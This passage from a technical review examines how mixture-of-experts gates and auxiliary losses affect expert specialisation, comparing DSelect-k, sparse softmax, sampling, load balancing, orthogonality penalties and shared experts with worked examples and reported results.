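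All the experts can learn at the start, and the output changes smoothly with the gate's parameters. But $S$ is flat at both ends of its range, so once a selector settles on one expert for an input, it gets no more gradient from that input. If the gate uses the same weights for every input, which Hazimeh and colleagues call static gating, the choice is then permanent. An input-dependent gate can still change, because other inputs update its parameters. In the tuned models, gates settled after 0.04% of the training steps in one MovieLens setting and after 80% on a task with overlapping pictures of clothes.

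Hazimeh and colleagues tested the gate alone by freezing the experts. They generated data from 4 experts, then had a new gate choose 4 from a set of 16, which contained exact copies of the original 4 and 12 random experts. DSelect-k chose all 4 copies, and top-k chose one.

They also trained complete models with 8 experts and one gate per task. MovieLens has two tasks, predicting whether a user will watch a film and how the user will rate it. In Multi-MNIST, the model has to identify two overlapping digits in an image. The table gives the MovieLens loss, multiplied by 10,000, when the first task had a weight of 0.9, and the Multi-MNIST accuracy on the first digit.

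| Gate | MovieLens loss | Experts used | First-digit accuracy | Experts used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax | 3,847 | 8 | 92.6% | 8 |
| Top-k | 3,741 | 2 | 92.3% | 4 |
| DSelect-k | 3,679 | 1.1 | 92.4% | 1.5 |
| No experts, shared layers | 3,687 | | 91.3% | |

On MovieLens, the soft gate did worst, and Hazimeh and colleagues suspect overfitting. The best gate used barely more than one expert per example and only narrowly beat a network without experts. Avoiding averaging clearly helped, but dividing the work among experts brought little benefit. On Multi-MNIST, the soft gate was slightly ahead, although it used all 8 experts.

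DSelect-k also beat top-k on all eight tasks of a large recommender system. On one task, DSelect-k had an AUC (a ranking score where 0.5 is chance) of 0.613 and top-k had 0.508. Each task had its own static gate, so the result is about sharing experts between tasks, not sending different inputs to different experts.

Hazimeh and colleagues also tested annealing by replacing the binary digits with a softmax whose temperature fell during training. On synthetic data with up to 128 tasks, this version selected the right experts less reliably than DSelect-k. When they replaced annealing with an entropy penalty, the selectors often chose the same expert, so the gate used about 2 experts instead of 4. Training DSelect-k took 0.6 to 1.5 times as much computation as training top-k.

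### Sparse versions of the softmax

Some alternatives to the softmax can return exact zeros without a fixed $k$. The best-known, sparsemax, returns the non-negative weights summing to one that are closest to the scores. If one expert scores $g < 1$ above three tied experts, its weight is $(1+3g)/4$. A lead of 0.5 gives it a weight of 0.625 and the others 0.125 each, and a lead of 1 or more gives it all the weight.

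The top weight changes smoothly up to that point, without the jump that top-k causes. Beyond it, neither the gate nor the excluded experts get any gradient from the input. Hazimeh and colleagues note that such functions cannot precisely control the number of experts used, so some inputs may use one expert and others all of them. Averaging can therefore persist on inputs for which the experts' scores are close.

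### Sampling one expert, and the competitive loss

A gate can also treat its weights as probabilities and draw one expert at random. One way to do this is to add Gumbel noise, random numbers from a particular skewed distribution, to the experts' scores and pick the expert with the largest total. This picks each expert with exactly its softmax probability, so in the four-expert example the top expert is chosen in 47.5% of draws.

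Averaged over the gate's random choices of expert, the squared error equals the competitive loss, so each expert learns from its own error. After training, the model can still average the experts' outputs, because the squared error of the blend is never larger than the competitive loss.

This makes the competitive loss useful in deep networks. A hidden layer has no target of its own, so comparing experts directly would require running all the later layers separately for each expert. The number of combinations multiplies with each additional mixture layer. Sampling needs only one run per example, but its gradient is noisier. When the experts produce the final prediction, designers can apply a loss to each expert directly, as Lin and colleagues did with a weight of 1%.

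A gate that picks an expert at random needs a substitute gradient, because the pick does not change smoothly with the scores. Kiselev used the straight-through estimate for a gate that takes the top expert without sampling. The model computes its output from that expert alone but updates the gate as if it had used the softmax weights. This update requires the outputs of all the experts. The Gumbel-softmax method instead replaces the random pick with a softmax over the noisy scores at a low temperature.

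Sampling did not help consistently in Hazimeh and colleagues' tests. On MovieLens, a static gate that samples its decisions with Gumbel-softmax had the highest loss of all the models under one weighting of the two tasks and one of the lowest under another.

### Dropping experts at random

Muqeeth and colleagues randomly switched off experts during training, which penalises experts that depend on a particular partner. The toy task of fitting $|x|$ with two straight lines shows the size of this penalty. The expected errors below assume that the gate rescales the remaining weights and redraws if it would drop both experts.

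| Pair of experts | Error without dropout | Error with 10% dropout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specialised (x and −x, weights 0.99 and 0.01) | 0.0001 | 0.12 |
| Under-specialised (both 0.5) | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Co-adapted (2x and −2x, weights 0.75 and 0.25) | 0 | 0.30 |

Dropout penalises co-adaptation most, but it also penalises specialisation, because no other expert can replace a dropped specialist. At a dropout rate of 10%, the two identical flat lines have a lower expected error than the specialists. At 5%, the specialists again have the lower expected error, at 0.063. This may be why dropout helped Muqeeth and colleagues' language model but not their image model, although they did not measure how the experts changed.

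### A suppressed expert recovers slowly

A sharp gate is a problem when it favours the wrong expert. The finding by Xu and colleagues that recovery time is inversely proportional to the starting weight comes from one equation. If $p$ is the weight of the suppressed one of two experts and $a$ is its advantage (the difference between the two experts' loss gradients), then

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2a\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

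One factor of $p(1-p)$ appears because changing a neglected expert's score hardly changes the loss, so the score gets a small gradient. The other appears because a change in the score hardly changes the weight. With a steady advantage of 1, an expert starting at weight $\epsilon$ takes about $1/(2\epsilon)$ units of time to recover to a weight of one half, which is 50 units for $\epsilon = 0.01$ and 500 for $\epsilon = 0.001$. Integrating the equation gives 54 and 506.

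The softmax causes the delay, not the expert's quality. With the same advantage, an update rule with only one of the two factors would take 4.6 and 6.9 units. Recovery can also be faster with more than two experts. If the experts with the most weight are also the ones whose weight most needs to fall, the suppressed expert gains weight as theirs declines, and its recovery time can grow only logarithmically in $1/\epsilon$.

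The formula also shows when cooling makes a wrong choice slow to correct. Suppose the worse of two experts leads by 1 point, and the better one's advantage is again 1. The time until their weights are equal is $\tau^2\left(\sinh(1/\tau) + 1/\tau\right)$, allowing for the faster learning at low temperatures.

| Temperature | Starting weight of the better expert | Time to reach equal weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
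| 1 | 0.27 | 2.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.034 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.00005 | 110 |

Moderate cooling shortens the recovery slightly because the gate learns faster. At a temperature of 0.1, the weight is so small that recovery takes longer despite the faster learning. Miao and colleagues found that the temperature schedule had little influence on quality except at extreme values, such as ending at 0.1. This fits the pattern, but their experiment does not isolate recovery.

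Xu and colleagues also studied recovery in a real network, a six-layer transformer with 8 experts per layer and top-2 routing, trained on news articles without a balancing penalty. They suppressed one expert in each of the four middle layers by setting its average weight to between 0.005 and 0.04, then continued training for 1,024 steps. They counted an expert as recovered when its average weight was at least 0.05 at two consecutive checks 64 steps apart.

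They then reran each case from the same state and with the same data, but for articles of one class they replaced the gate gradients of the suppressed expert and a strong rival with the average of the two. This removed the signal that distinguished the two experts on that class. The mean recovery time, counting failures as 1,024 steps, rose from 796 to 840 steps, an increase of 44 (95% interval 31 to 58). When the model also capped the number of tokens per expert, the difference was 59 steps.

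The experiment shows that recovery depends partly on a gradient that distinguishes experts by type of input. It doesn't test the $1/(2\epsilon)$ law, because the advantage was not held steady and the gate had eight experts. Under unmodified training without caps, 11% of experts that started at 0.005 recovered in time, compared with 86% of those that started at 0.04, but the second group had much less weight to regain. Xu and colleagues did not run a control that removed an equally large but unrelated part of the gradient, so weaker updates in general could explain some of the delay.

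### Load balancing

Developers usually counter the concentration of routing on a few experts by penalising uneven loads. Dalaq and Behzad penalise the squared coefficient of variation, which is the variance of the experts' loads divided by the square of their mean. It is 1.08 for loads of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and 0 when all loads are equal.

The penalty of Miao and colleagues, which follows Switch Transformer, multiplies each expert's share of the tokens by its average softmax weight and adds up the products:

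$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{balance}} = \alpha N \sum_{i=1}^N (\text{share of tokens sent to } i) \times (\text{average weight of } i).$$

With 16 experts, the sum times $N$ is 1 if the load is even and 16 if one expert gets everything. This penalty doesn't work for a soft gate, because every expert receives every token. All the shares are then 1 and the average weights always add up to 1, so the penalty is constant and has no gradient. A soft gate needs a penalty that uses only the weights, such as the squared coefficient of variation.

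Balancing penalties also have trouble restoring load to an expert that the gate has already shut out, because their gradient passes through the same softmax. Kiselev trained a top-1 gate over two experts with a strong built-in bias towards one of them and added the penalty $\lambda\sum_i(\bar p_i - 1/2)^2$, where $\bar p_i$ is the average softmax weight of expert $i$. Small values of $\lambda$ hardly changed the load, but above a threshold the load became much more even and the error fell.

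Bias-based balancing avoids this obstacle. The gate adds an adjustable bias to each expert's score before choosing the top $k$. After each batch, the training program raises the bias for experts that received too few tokens and lowers it for those that received too many. This adjustment doesn't use a gradient, so it doesn't shrink with the expert's weight.

Neither method makes the experts specialise. Suppose a soft gate over two experts gives expert 1 a weight of 0.8 on input group A and 0.5 on group B. If the groups are equally common, expert 1's average load is 0.65. Lowering its bias by 0.69 changes the weights to 0.67 and 0.33, which balances the load. But the odds in favour of expert 1 are still four times as high in group A as in group B. A gate that ignored the input would still ignore it after such a change. Xu and colleagues prove that a bias shared by all inputs leaves such contrasts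 between groups unchanged.

In a small transformer with 6 experts, trained on news articles, a balancing penalty raised the number of different experts that ranked first for some group of articles from 2.8 to 3.7. But the gate did not become more sensitive to the input. The average difference between the groups' weights was 0.266 without the penalty and 0.241 with it, a change well within the variation between runs.

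### The designs compared

For $N$ experts, the last column gives the number that run for each input.

| Design | What it prevents | What it risks | Experts run, training / use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low fixed temperature | Cancelling errors, except near ties | Very slow recovery of suppressed experts, unstable steps | N / N |
| Annealing to top-1 | Early commitment, then averaging | Concentration if the gate cools too far | N at first, then 1 / 1 |
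| Top-k with noise | Averaging beyond k experts | Jumps at the cut-off, co-adaptation within the chosen k | k / k |
| DSelect-k | Averaging beyond k experts, jumps | A choice that freezes early | N at first, then k or fewer / k or fewer |
| Sparse softmax | Averaging when one score leads clearly | No gradient for excluded experts, no control of the number | Varies |
| Sampling one expert | Cancelling errors | Noisy or approximate gradients | 1, or N with straight-through / 1 or N |
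| Competitive loss | Cancelling errors | Slower separation at the start, identical generalists | N, plus later layers for each / 1 or N |
| Expert dropout | Dependence on particular partners | Favouring generalists over specialists | Slightly under N / N |
| Balancing penalty | Uneven loads | Even use of interchangeable experts, weak effect on excluded ones | Almost no extra |
| Bias-based balancing | Uneven loads, permanent exclusion | Even use of interchangeable experts | Almost no extra |

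## Which losses and architectures keep experts different?

The gate designs above set how much each expert contributes, but not what it learns. Other remedies change the experts' inputs, outputs or gradients. Most published tests of these remedies use top-k routing, and some of the results would not hold for soft routing.

### Making the outputs orthogonal

Hendawy, Peters and D'Eramo (2023), in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Mixture of Orthogonal Experts*, designed a soft-routed mixture for agents that learn many tasks at once. Each expert turns the agent's current state into a vector $u_i$. Before blending, the Gram–Schmidt process removes from each vector whatever points along the earlier ones and scales the rest to length one:

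$$\tilde v_i = u_i - \sum_{j<i} \langle v_j, u_i\rangle\, v_j, \qquad v_i = \frac{\tilde v_i}{\lVert \tilde v_i \rVert}.$$

Suppose two experts return (3, 4) and (4, 3), which have a cosine similarity of 0.96. Scaling the first to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8). The second has a dot product of 4.8 with this vector, and subtracting 4.8 × (0.6, 0.8) from it leaves (1.12, −0.84). Scaling that to length 1 gives (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to (0.6, 0.8).

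A small linear network then computes one weight per expert from the task's identity, and the model adds up the weighted vectors. The weights can be negative. All the experts run for every input, but a given task always uses the same blend, so the experts can specialise only by task.

Constraining the experts' vectors to be orthogonal and of length one prevents them from cancelling each other. The length of the blend is then the square root of the summed squared weights, so one expert's contribution cannot grow while another's offsets it. But the constraint does not determine which expert has which skill, because rotating all the experts' vectors among themselves, and every task's weights to match, gives the same blends.

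Orthogonality after this step also doesn't show that the experts' original outputs differ much. If the second expert had returned (3.01, 4), almost a copy of the first, the remainder would be (0.0064, −0.0048), and scaling would again give (0.8, −0.6). The step magnifies the difference 125 times. This gives training a strong signal for making the difference useful, but the measured similarity between the final vectors would be zero from the start of training.

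Hendawy and colleagues tested the method on MetaWorld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. The table gives average success rates after 20 million steps.

| Method | 10 tasks | 50 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Orthogonal experts (4 and 6 experts) | 88.7% | 72.9% |
| Best earlier method | 85.4% | 57.3% |
| One network for all tasks | 62.9% | 49.3% |

On 10 tasks, the mixture with orthogonal experts beat the best earlier method by less than the standard deviation between runs (5.6 points), but on 50 tasks its lead was far larger. Removing the Gram–Schmidt step made the mixture clearly worse on 50 tasks, so the step itself helped. On seven maze tasks, four orthogonal experts roughly matched eight ordinary ones, and the order in which Gram–Schmidt processed the experts hardly mattered. Orthogonal experts also worked better than ordinary ones when they were frozen after training and reused on new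 mazes.

The single-network scores come from earlier work, and the maze experiments compare several encoders with one encoder of the same design. Neither comparison shows how well a single network as large as the whole mixture would perform.

### Penalising similar outputs

A designer could instead add a penalty to the loss without modifying the experts' outputs. Rewarding the spread of those outputs directly does not work. If two equally weighted experts return $t + c$ and $t - c$ for a target $t$, their blend is exactly right and their spread is $c^2$, so a loss that subtracts any positive multiple of the spread falls without limit as $c$ grows. Published penalties therefore use bounded or angle-based measures of similarity.

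*Collaboration through Diversity and Specialization via Orthogonality for Improved LoRA-based MoE* (2026) uses the squared cosine between LoRA experts' outputs on the same input, averaged over all pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}} = \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i \ne j} \left( \frac{\langle f_i(x), f_j(x) \rangle}{\lVert f_i(x) \rVert\, \lVert f_j(x) \rVert} \right)^2.$$

The cosine needs to be squared because a penalty on the plain cosine would be lowest for opposite outputs, which cancel. But the squared version penalises useful opposites as much as harmful ones. In the toy task of fitting $|x|$ with two lines, the outputs are single numbers, so every pair of non-zero outputs has a squared cosine of 1, including the specialists $x$ and $-x$.

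With longer outputs, the penalty favours experts that each supply part of the answer. Suppose the target is (1, 1) and two experts have equal weights.

| Experts' outputs | Blended loss | Competitive loss | Squared cosine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1) and (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (2, 0) and (0, 2) | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The penalty selects the second pair, in which neither expert is right alone. With any number of experts, if the blend equals a non-zero target and the outputs are mutually orthogonal, an expert can be right alone only if it has all the weight. Under soft routing, the penalty therefore tends to divide the output among the experts rather than the inputs. The robot policies of Laprevotte and colleagues, whose experts divided the robot's base and gripper between them, fit this pattern. This may work well in a hidden layer, since later layers can use the parts.

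Hendawy and colleagues also compared Gram–Schmidt with a cosine penalty on the maze tasks. The penalty did worse on all three sets of tasks, although they tested only one penalty strength.

### Penalties in sparse language models

Do, Le and Tran (2025), in *SimSMoE*, penalise the centred kernel alignment (CKA) between experts, mostly with top-2 routing. Comparing every pair would mean running every expert (64 experts form 2,016 pairs), which defeats the purpose of sparse routing. Their training program instead proceeds as follows:

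1. Count how many tokens each pair of experts has in common.
2. At set intervals, compute the CKA of selected pairs, after passing their outputs through a small extra network.
3. Add the CKA to the loss only if it exceeds a threshold, for which 0.5 is a good starting value.

The selection is based on the finding that experts that share more tokens have more similar outputs. Under soft routing, every pair of experts shares every token, so if the finding holds there, their outputs should be the most similar.

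The gains in language modelling were small but consistent. In a model with about 1 billion parameters, the error fell from 1.10 to 1.08 bits per character with top-2 routing, and from 1.10 to 1.09 with top-8. Do and colleagues report that the benefit shrinks above four active experts, where they consider collapse less of a problem. The same penalty is therefore unlikely to produce a large gain under soft routing, even though the experts overlap more there.

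In fine-tuning experiments with a BERT language model on GLUE, the average score rose from 77.8 to 79.0. About two-thirds of the increase came from CoLA, a noisy grammar dataset that also accounts for most of SMEAR's lead. All the comparisons are with other sparse mixtures.

Guo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE*, combine a penalty on the experts with one on the gate. For each token, the first takes the outputs of the selected experts and adds up the squared lengths of their projections onto one another:

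$$\mathcal{L}_o = \sum_{j \ne k} \left\lVert \frac{\langle f_j, f_k \rangle}{\langle f_k, f_k \rangle}\, f_k \right\rVert^2.$$

This equals the squared cosine multiplied by the squared length of $f_j$, so shrinking the experts' outputs also lowers it. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), each term is 23.0. Halving both vectors reduces each term to 5.8 without changing the angle between them.

The second penalty is the negative variance of each expert's gate weight across tokens. In the earlier example with four classes and four experts, a one-to-one gate has a variance of 0.19 per expert. The uniform gate and a gate that always picks expert 1 both have a variance of 0, so this term rewards routing that depends on the input. It would work unchanged with a soft gate.

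Guo and colleagues fine-tuned three sparse language models on 11 benchmarks, with LoRA adapters in both the router and the experts. Their method scored highest in 29 of the 33 combinations of model and benchmark. On the school mathematics test GSM8K, DeepSeek-MoE-16B scored 35.0% with their method, 30.1% with the best competing scheme, and 15.7% with an ordinary balancing loss. Each of the method's two penalties also helped on its own.

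However, part of the gain comes from undoing harm done by the usual balancing loss, which penalises uneven loads. On these narrow tasks, fine-tuning without any extra loss also beat fine-tuning with the balancing loss alone, and it produced less overlap between experts.

A comparable method produced much smaller gains on a stronger model. *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026) reports scores for Qwen3-30B-A3B fine-tuned with a balancing loss, with and without two further losses. Adding the two losses raised the HumanEval score from 92.07% to 95.73%, or six more of its 164 programming problems. The score on a set of 500 mathematics problems rose from 94.0% to 94.2%, or one more problem. The average on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, rose by 0.9 points, but the score on its humanities part fell by 0.5.

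### Removing shared gradient directions

Jeong and Kim object to similarity penalties because the penalties can conflict with the task, and because outputs pushed far enough apart may become opposite and cancel, as in learner collusion. *Nash Bargaining for Gate-Free Mixture-of-Experts*, by Agarap, Benavides and Venturina, describes a related problem in ensembles, where simply adding the members' scores causes destructive interference. Their method drops the gate and uses a loss that trains experts to suppress their own activations.

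GaP-MoE, the method of Jeong and Kim, leaves the loss alone and edits the gradients. With top-2 routing, the training program draws one of the two selected experts as leader, with probability proportional to the gate weights. The leader learns normally. The other expert, the follower, learns from

$$g^{*} = (I - \alpha\, Q^\top Q)\, g,$$

where $g$ is the gradient on the follower's output, $\alpha$ sets the strength, and the rows of $Q$ are the directions of the leader's last 8 or 16 average gradients.

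For any one token, a blended loss gives both experts the same gradient apart from a scale factor. Removing the leader's current gradient would therefore leave the follower with no gradient, so $Q$ holds past gradients instead. If the leader's stored direction is (1, 0) and the follower's gradient is (0.6, 0.8), removing that direction entirely leaves the follower with (0, 0.8). In effect, the leader corrects errors that persist from step to step, and the follower learns only from new ones.

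Jeong and Kim tested the method with 4 experts per layer and averaged three runs. The program applies the projection when the similarity between the two experts' recent gradients is above the threshold in the table.

| Model | GLUE average, fine-tuned | Perplexity, trained from scratch | Perplexity with random routing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary top-2 mixture | 81.96 | 78.80 | 83.63 |
| Projection above a similarity of 0.7 | 81.98 | 76.50 | 82.44 |
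| Projection always | 82.06 | | 81.35 |

Higher GLUE scores and lower perplexity are better, with perplexity measured here on the WikiText-103 text collection. Constant projection made the experts' outputs much less similar in a fine-tuned model, but the GLUE average rose by only 0.1.

In the last column, the gate was untrained and every token went to two experts chosen at random. At the threshold of 0.7, this random routing raised perplexity by 5.94 with projection and by 4.83 without it. Jeong and Kim's figures therefore don't support their conclusion that their method is more robust to a failed router because its performance drops less.

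Constant projection lowered perplexity by 2.28 even with random routing, where experts cannot specialise because each one sees the same mix of tokens. At least some of the method's benefit therefore comes from something other than dividing the inputs among experts, perhaps from making updates less redundant.

### Rewarding a link between experts and tasks

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Mod-Squad*, turned the mutual information between task and expert into a training objective for vision models that learn several tasks. They add up the gate's weights over all the images of a task to get $P(E \mid T)$, and then train on

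$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{T} w_T \mathcal{L}_T - w_{MI} \sum_{\text{layers}} I(T; E),$$

with $w_{MI} = 0.001$. Raising $I(T;E)$ concentrates each task on few experts while spreading the total load evenly. A conventional balancing loss applied within each task has the opposite effect, because it makes every task use every expert.

These models use top-k routing, but the mutual information term could also be used with a soft gate because its formula needs only the gate weights. The term has little effect near the symmetric state. With two tasks and two experts, mirrored gate weights of 0.51 and 0.49 give a mutual information of 0.0003 bits, compared with 0.53 bits for weights of 0.9 and 0.1. At exactly equal weights the gradient is zero. Otherwise, the term amplifies any existing difference in the gate's weights, whether or not the favoured expert is better at the task, and the experts then separate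 because they receive different data.

Chen and colleagues measured the average improvement over separately trained single-task networks on 13 tasks from Taskonomy, a large collection of labelled indoor scenes.

| Model | Parameters | Operations per image | Average improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One shared network | 90 million | 18.5 billion | 2.8% |
| M³ViT, an earlier mixture | 176 million | 19.7 billion | 3.3% |
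| Mod-Squad with feed-forward experts only | 176 million | 19.7 billion | 3.9% |
| Full Mod-Squad | 201 million | 19.7 billion | 5.6% |
| Full Mod-Squad, pruned for one task | at most 117 million | 18.4 billion | 5.6% |

The full model doubles the shared network's lead over the single-task networks, but it also has more than twice as many parameters. The two middle mixtures match in size and computation, and M³ViT encourages each task to use all the experts. The 0.6-point gap between these two mixtures is a better estimate of what the new loss contributes, though they may differ in other details.

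The pruning result is good evidence of specialisation by task. Removing the experts that a task rarely uses did not reduce performance. When Chen and colleagues pruned a mixture with the same architecture and a standard balancing loss in the same way, it performed much worse. However, each task has its own gate, as in the recommender systems described earlier.

A model without task labels needs another way to group its inputs. *An Efficient General-Purpose Modular Vision Model via Multi-Task Heterogeneous Training* (2023) groups images by the dataset they come from. Choosing a poor grouping, or pushing experts too hard to specialise, could do harm, as the balancing penalty did on CIFAR-100.

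Lv, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Coupling Experts and Routers in Mixture-of-Experts via an Auxiliary Loss*, link the gate to the experts without labels. They use each expert's routing vector as a stand-in for the tokens the gate sends to that expert. They then pass slightly altered copies of these vectors through the experts and constrain the resulting activations so that routing decisions match what the experts can do.

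### Separating the classes before the gate

A gate separates two groups of inputs slowly if their vectors are close together. Agarap and Azcarraga (2026), in *Mixture of Experts with Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, therefore train the network that feeds the gate and experts to group images by class. For a batch of $b$ images with distances $d_{ij}$ between their vectors, the soft nearest neighbour loss is

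$$\ell = -\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i} \log \frac{\sum_{j \ne i,\; y_j = y_i} e^{-d_{ij}/T}}{\sum_{k \ne i} e^{-d_{ik}/T}}.$$

With $T = 1$, an image that has one neighbour of its own class and one of another class, both at distance 1, contributes 0.69. If the other-class neighbour moves to distance 5, the contribution falls to 0.02.

The experts train on a competitive loss, with cross-entropy in place of squared error, and only the top expert answers at test time. The experiment is therefore soft-routed in training but has no averaged output. Agarap and Azcarraga report these averages over five runs:

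| Dataset | Accuracy without the loss | Accuracy with it | Cosine between experts' weights, without | With |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 99.36% | 99.25% | 0.0003 | 0.0004 |
| FashionMNIST | 91.33% | 91.61% | 0.0003 | −0.0001 |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.91% | 71.23% | 0.0005 | 0.0003 |
| CIFAR-100 | 35.75% | 36.74% | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |

They say the baseline experts for CIFAR-100 are redundant and the new loss halves that redundancy. But their table lists the similarities multiplied by 100, so the baseline cosine was 0.002 and the weights were already almost exactly orthogonal. Orthogonal weights are also weak evidence of what experts compute, as Kim's failed penalty on weight overlap showed. Accuracy changed by −0.1 to +1.0 points, and the change for CIFAR-10 was not statistically significant.

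The method may also weaken the pressure to specialise. Clearer groups help the gate tell inputs apart, but experts divide a task only if a compromise between them leaves an error. Once the features separate the classes, one expert may be able to classify everything. This would fit the finding that routing became slightly less concentrated on three of the four datasets, although Agarap and Azcarraga interpret the change as flexible collaboration between diverse experts.

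It is unclear whether the soft nearest neighbour loss should be minimised or maximised in hidden layers. Agarap and Azcarraga minimise it, but *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss* (2019) proposes maximising it. The paper reports that classes became more mixed during training in every layer of a ResNet's last block except the final one, apparently because lower layers learn features that several classes share.

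### Shared experts and task-owned experts

Experts may overlap simply because all of them need the same basic knowledge. Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMoE*, give that knowledge a place of its own. In each layer, a few shared experts process every token at full weight, and a gate chooses among the rest:

$$h = u + \sum_{i \in \text{shared}} f_i(u) + \sum_{i \in \text{routed}} g_i(u)\, f_i(u).$$

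Some mixture-of-experts models split each expert into several smaller ones and activate proportionally more of them. Choosing 2 of 16 experts allows 120 combinations, while choosing 8 of 64 allows about 4.4 billion with the same amount of computation.

A soft gate could use shared experts too, but the blended loss would not force common knowledge into them. Because softmax weights add up to one, moving any function from the shared expert into every routed expert leaves the output unchanged. Under plain gradient descent, however, the shared expert learns faster. Suppose one shared expert and 8 equally weighted routed experts start from zero, and their outputs are free parameters. The shared expert then learns 8 times as fast as each routed expert and ends up supplying 8/9 of the common function. Optimisers of the Adam family largely cancel this advantage, so the shared expert supplies closer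 to half.

A shared expert of this kind would reduce duplication but would not make the routed experts diverge, because divergence depends on the error left by the function they have in common. For example, if each expert is a straight line, adding a shared line does not improve the best single-line fit to $|x|$.

Dai and colleagues tested both changes together in models with top-k routing. Their 2-billion-parameter model matched a conventional mixture with 2.9 billion parameters, which had 1.5 times the expert parameters and computation. A 16-billion-parameter version performed about as well as LLaMA2 7B, an ordinary network, while using about 40% of the computation.

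Recommender systems can go further and separate experts by task, because they know which task each prediction serves. *Progressive Layered Extraction (PLE)* (Tang, Liu et al., 2020) reserves some experts for each task and shares others. Soft gates blend each task's own experts with the shared ones over several layers. A task's own experts receive no direct gradient from the other tasks' losses, so the architecture itself keeps the tasks' experts different.

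Tang and colleagues developed their model for Tencent's video recommender, where an earlier design shared all its experts among the tasks and gave each task its own gate. That design improved the prediction of how much of a video users watch by only 0.0001 over separate models for each task. Tang and colleagues note that its gates could in theory have learned the same separation as the new model by ignoring some experts, but that training hardly ever leads to this. In a live test, the new model raised the number of views by 2.23% and watch time by 1.84% over the best earlier multi-task models. This is one of the few large-scale results with soft gates, and it agrees with the rule-based experiments, in which a given division beat a learned one.

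### Does enforced difference help?

| Remedy | Routing in the tests | Result | Compared with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gram–Schmidt step | Soft, weights set by task | 72.9% success on 50 tasks against 57.3% | Other multi-task methods, same mixture without the step |
| CKA penalty | Top-k | 0.01 to 0.02 fewer bits per character at 1 billion parameters | Other sparse mixtures |
| Orthogonality and variance losses | Top-k | Best in 29 of 33 comparisons | Other training schemes for mixtures |
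| Gradient projection | Top-2 | 0.1 points on GLUE, 2.3 lower perplexity | Same mixture without projection |
| Mutual-information loss | Top-k | About 0.6 points at equal size | Another mixture, smaller single networks |
| Soft nearest neighbour loss | Soft in training, top-1 in use | −0.1 to +1.0 points | Same mixture without the loss |
| Shared and smaller experts | Top-k | Matches a mixture with 1.5 times the expert parameters | Mixtures and single networks |
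| Task-owned experts | Soft | 2.23% more views | Other multi-task models |

The two soft-routed designs with large gains both give the gate a fixed task label. This removes the hardest part of the problem, which is finding a useful division and routing by it at the same time. Penalties that must make experts differ without such a label gave mostly modest gains, except where the baseline was weak.

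The best amount of difference between experts also seems to vary, since Laprevotte and colleagues' overlap penalty gave mixed results. *MME* (2026), a model for classifying 3D shapes, combines a diversity loss with a similarity loss, and a reinforcement-learning agent adjusts the balance between them throughout training. That design makes sense only if experts can be too different as well as too alike.

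Few studies compare a mixture with a single network of the same size. Dai and colleagues did, and their 2-billion-parameter mixture came close to the single network's performance but did not exceed it. They treat the single network as the upper bound for a mixture of its size. A sparse mixture can be worth building even if it falls short of that bound, because it saves computation. A soft-routed mixture that averages outputs does not save computation, so it has to be more accurate than the single network to be worth building.

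## Do the experts in sparse language models specialise?

Top-k routing is the usual remedy for averaging. In a language model that runs 8 of 128 experts on each token, each expert learns from a sixteenth of the tokens on average, so it has far more room to specialise than an expert in a soft-routed mixture, which learns from all of them. Researchers still disagree about whether sparse experts do specialise. Some find experts for law or code, while others find that routers mostly sort tokens by surface properties such as the word itself.

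### The pull towards routing vectors

Chi and colleagues gave an early reason for doubt when they derived how the gate acts on the token vectors it receives. Let $h$ be a token's vector, $e_i$ the routing vector of expert $i$, $u_i$ that expert's output and $g$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. For a softmax gate at temperature 1, their formula for the part of the gradient on $h$ that flows through the gate rearranges to

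$$\sum_i p_i\,(u_i \cdot g)\,(e_i - \bar e), \qquad \bar e = \sum_j p_j e_j.$$

If more of expert $i$'s output would lower the loss, $u_i \cdot g$ is negative and gradient descent moves the token towards that expert's routing vector and away from the average routing vector. Tokens that go to the same expert therefore tend to move closer together, within the space of at most $N$ dimensions described earlier.

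Their remedy, the cosine router, projects each token from 768 dimensions down to 16 (half the number of experts), scales the projected token and the routing vectors to length one, and uses their dot product as the score. The score then depends only on direction, so a longer routing vector no longer raises an expert's score. Because all scores lie between −1 and 1, the largest weight that any of 32 experts could reach would be 0.19, so the router also learns a temperature.

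Chi and colleagues trained a 12-layer model on text in 94 languages. The cosine router reached a perplexity of 18.72 on masked words, compared with 19.02 for ordinary top-1 routing and 23.51 for a model without experts. Their average scores on seven cross-lingual tests were 65.3, 63.8 and 61.4 respectively. The router's projection and scaling helped only when used together. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the full router scored 72.2%, compared with 71.5% without the projection, 71.4% without the scaling and 71.6% without either.

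The number of dimensions doesn't explain these gains, because the projection confines the gate's pull to 16 dimensions instead of 32. The evidence for collapse is also indirect. Chi and colleagues measured the ratio of the spread of token vectors within classes to the spread between classes. This ratio fell during training with the ordinary router and rose with the cosine router. A fall can mean that each class is shrinking or that the classes are moving apart, which would help a gate distinguish them.

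Later work has weakened the case for the cosine router as a general solution. *On the Role of Discrete Representation in Sparse Mixture of Experts* (Do, Pham and colleagues, 2024) compared it with a plain router in models of 20 and 210 million parameters. On two word-level text collections, the cosine router had the higher perplexity in all eight comparisons, though usually by less than one point. It did slightly better in most of the fine-tuning tests. Do and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but it was not the plain router.

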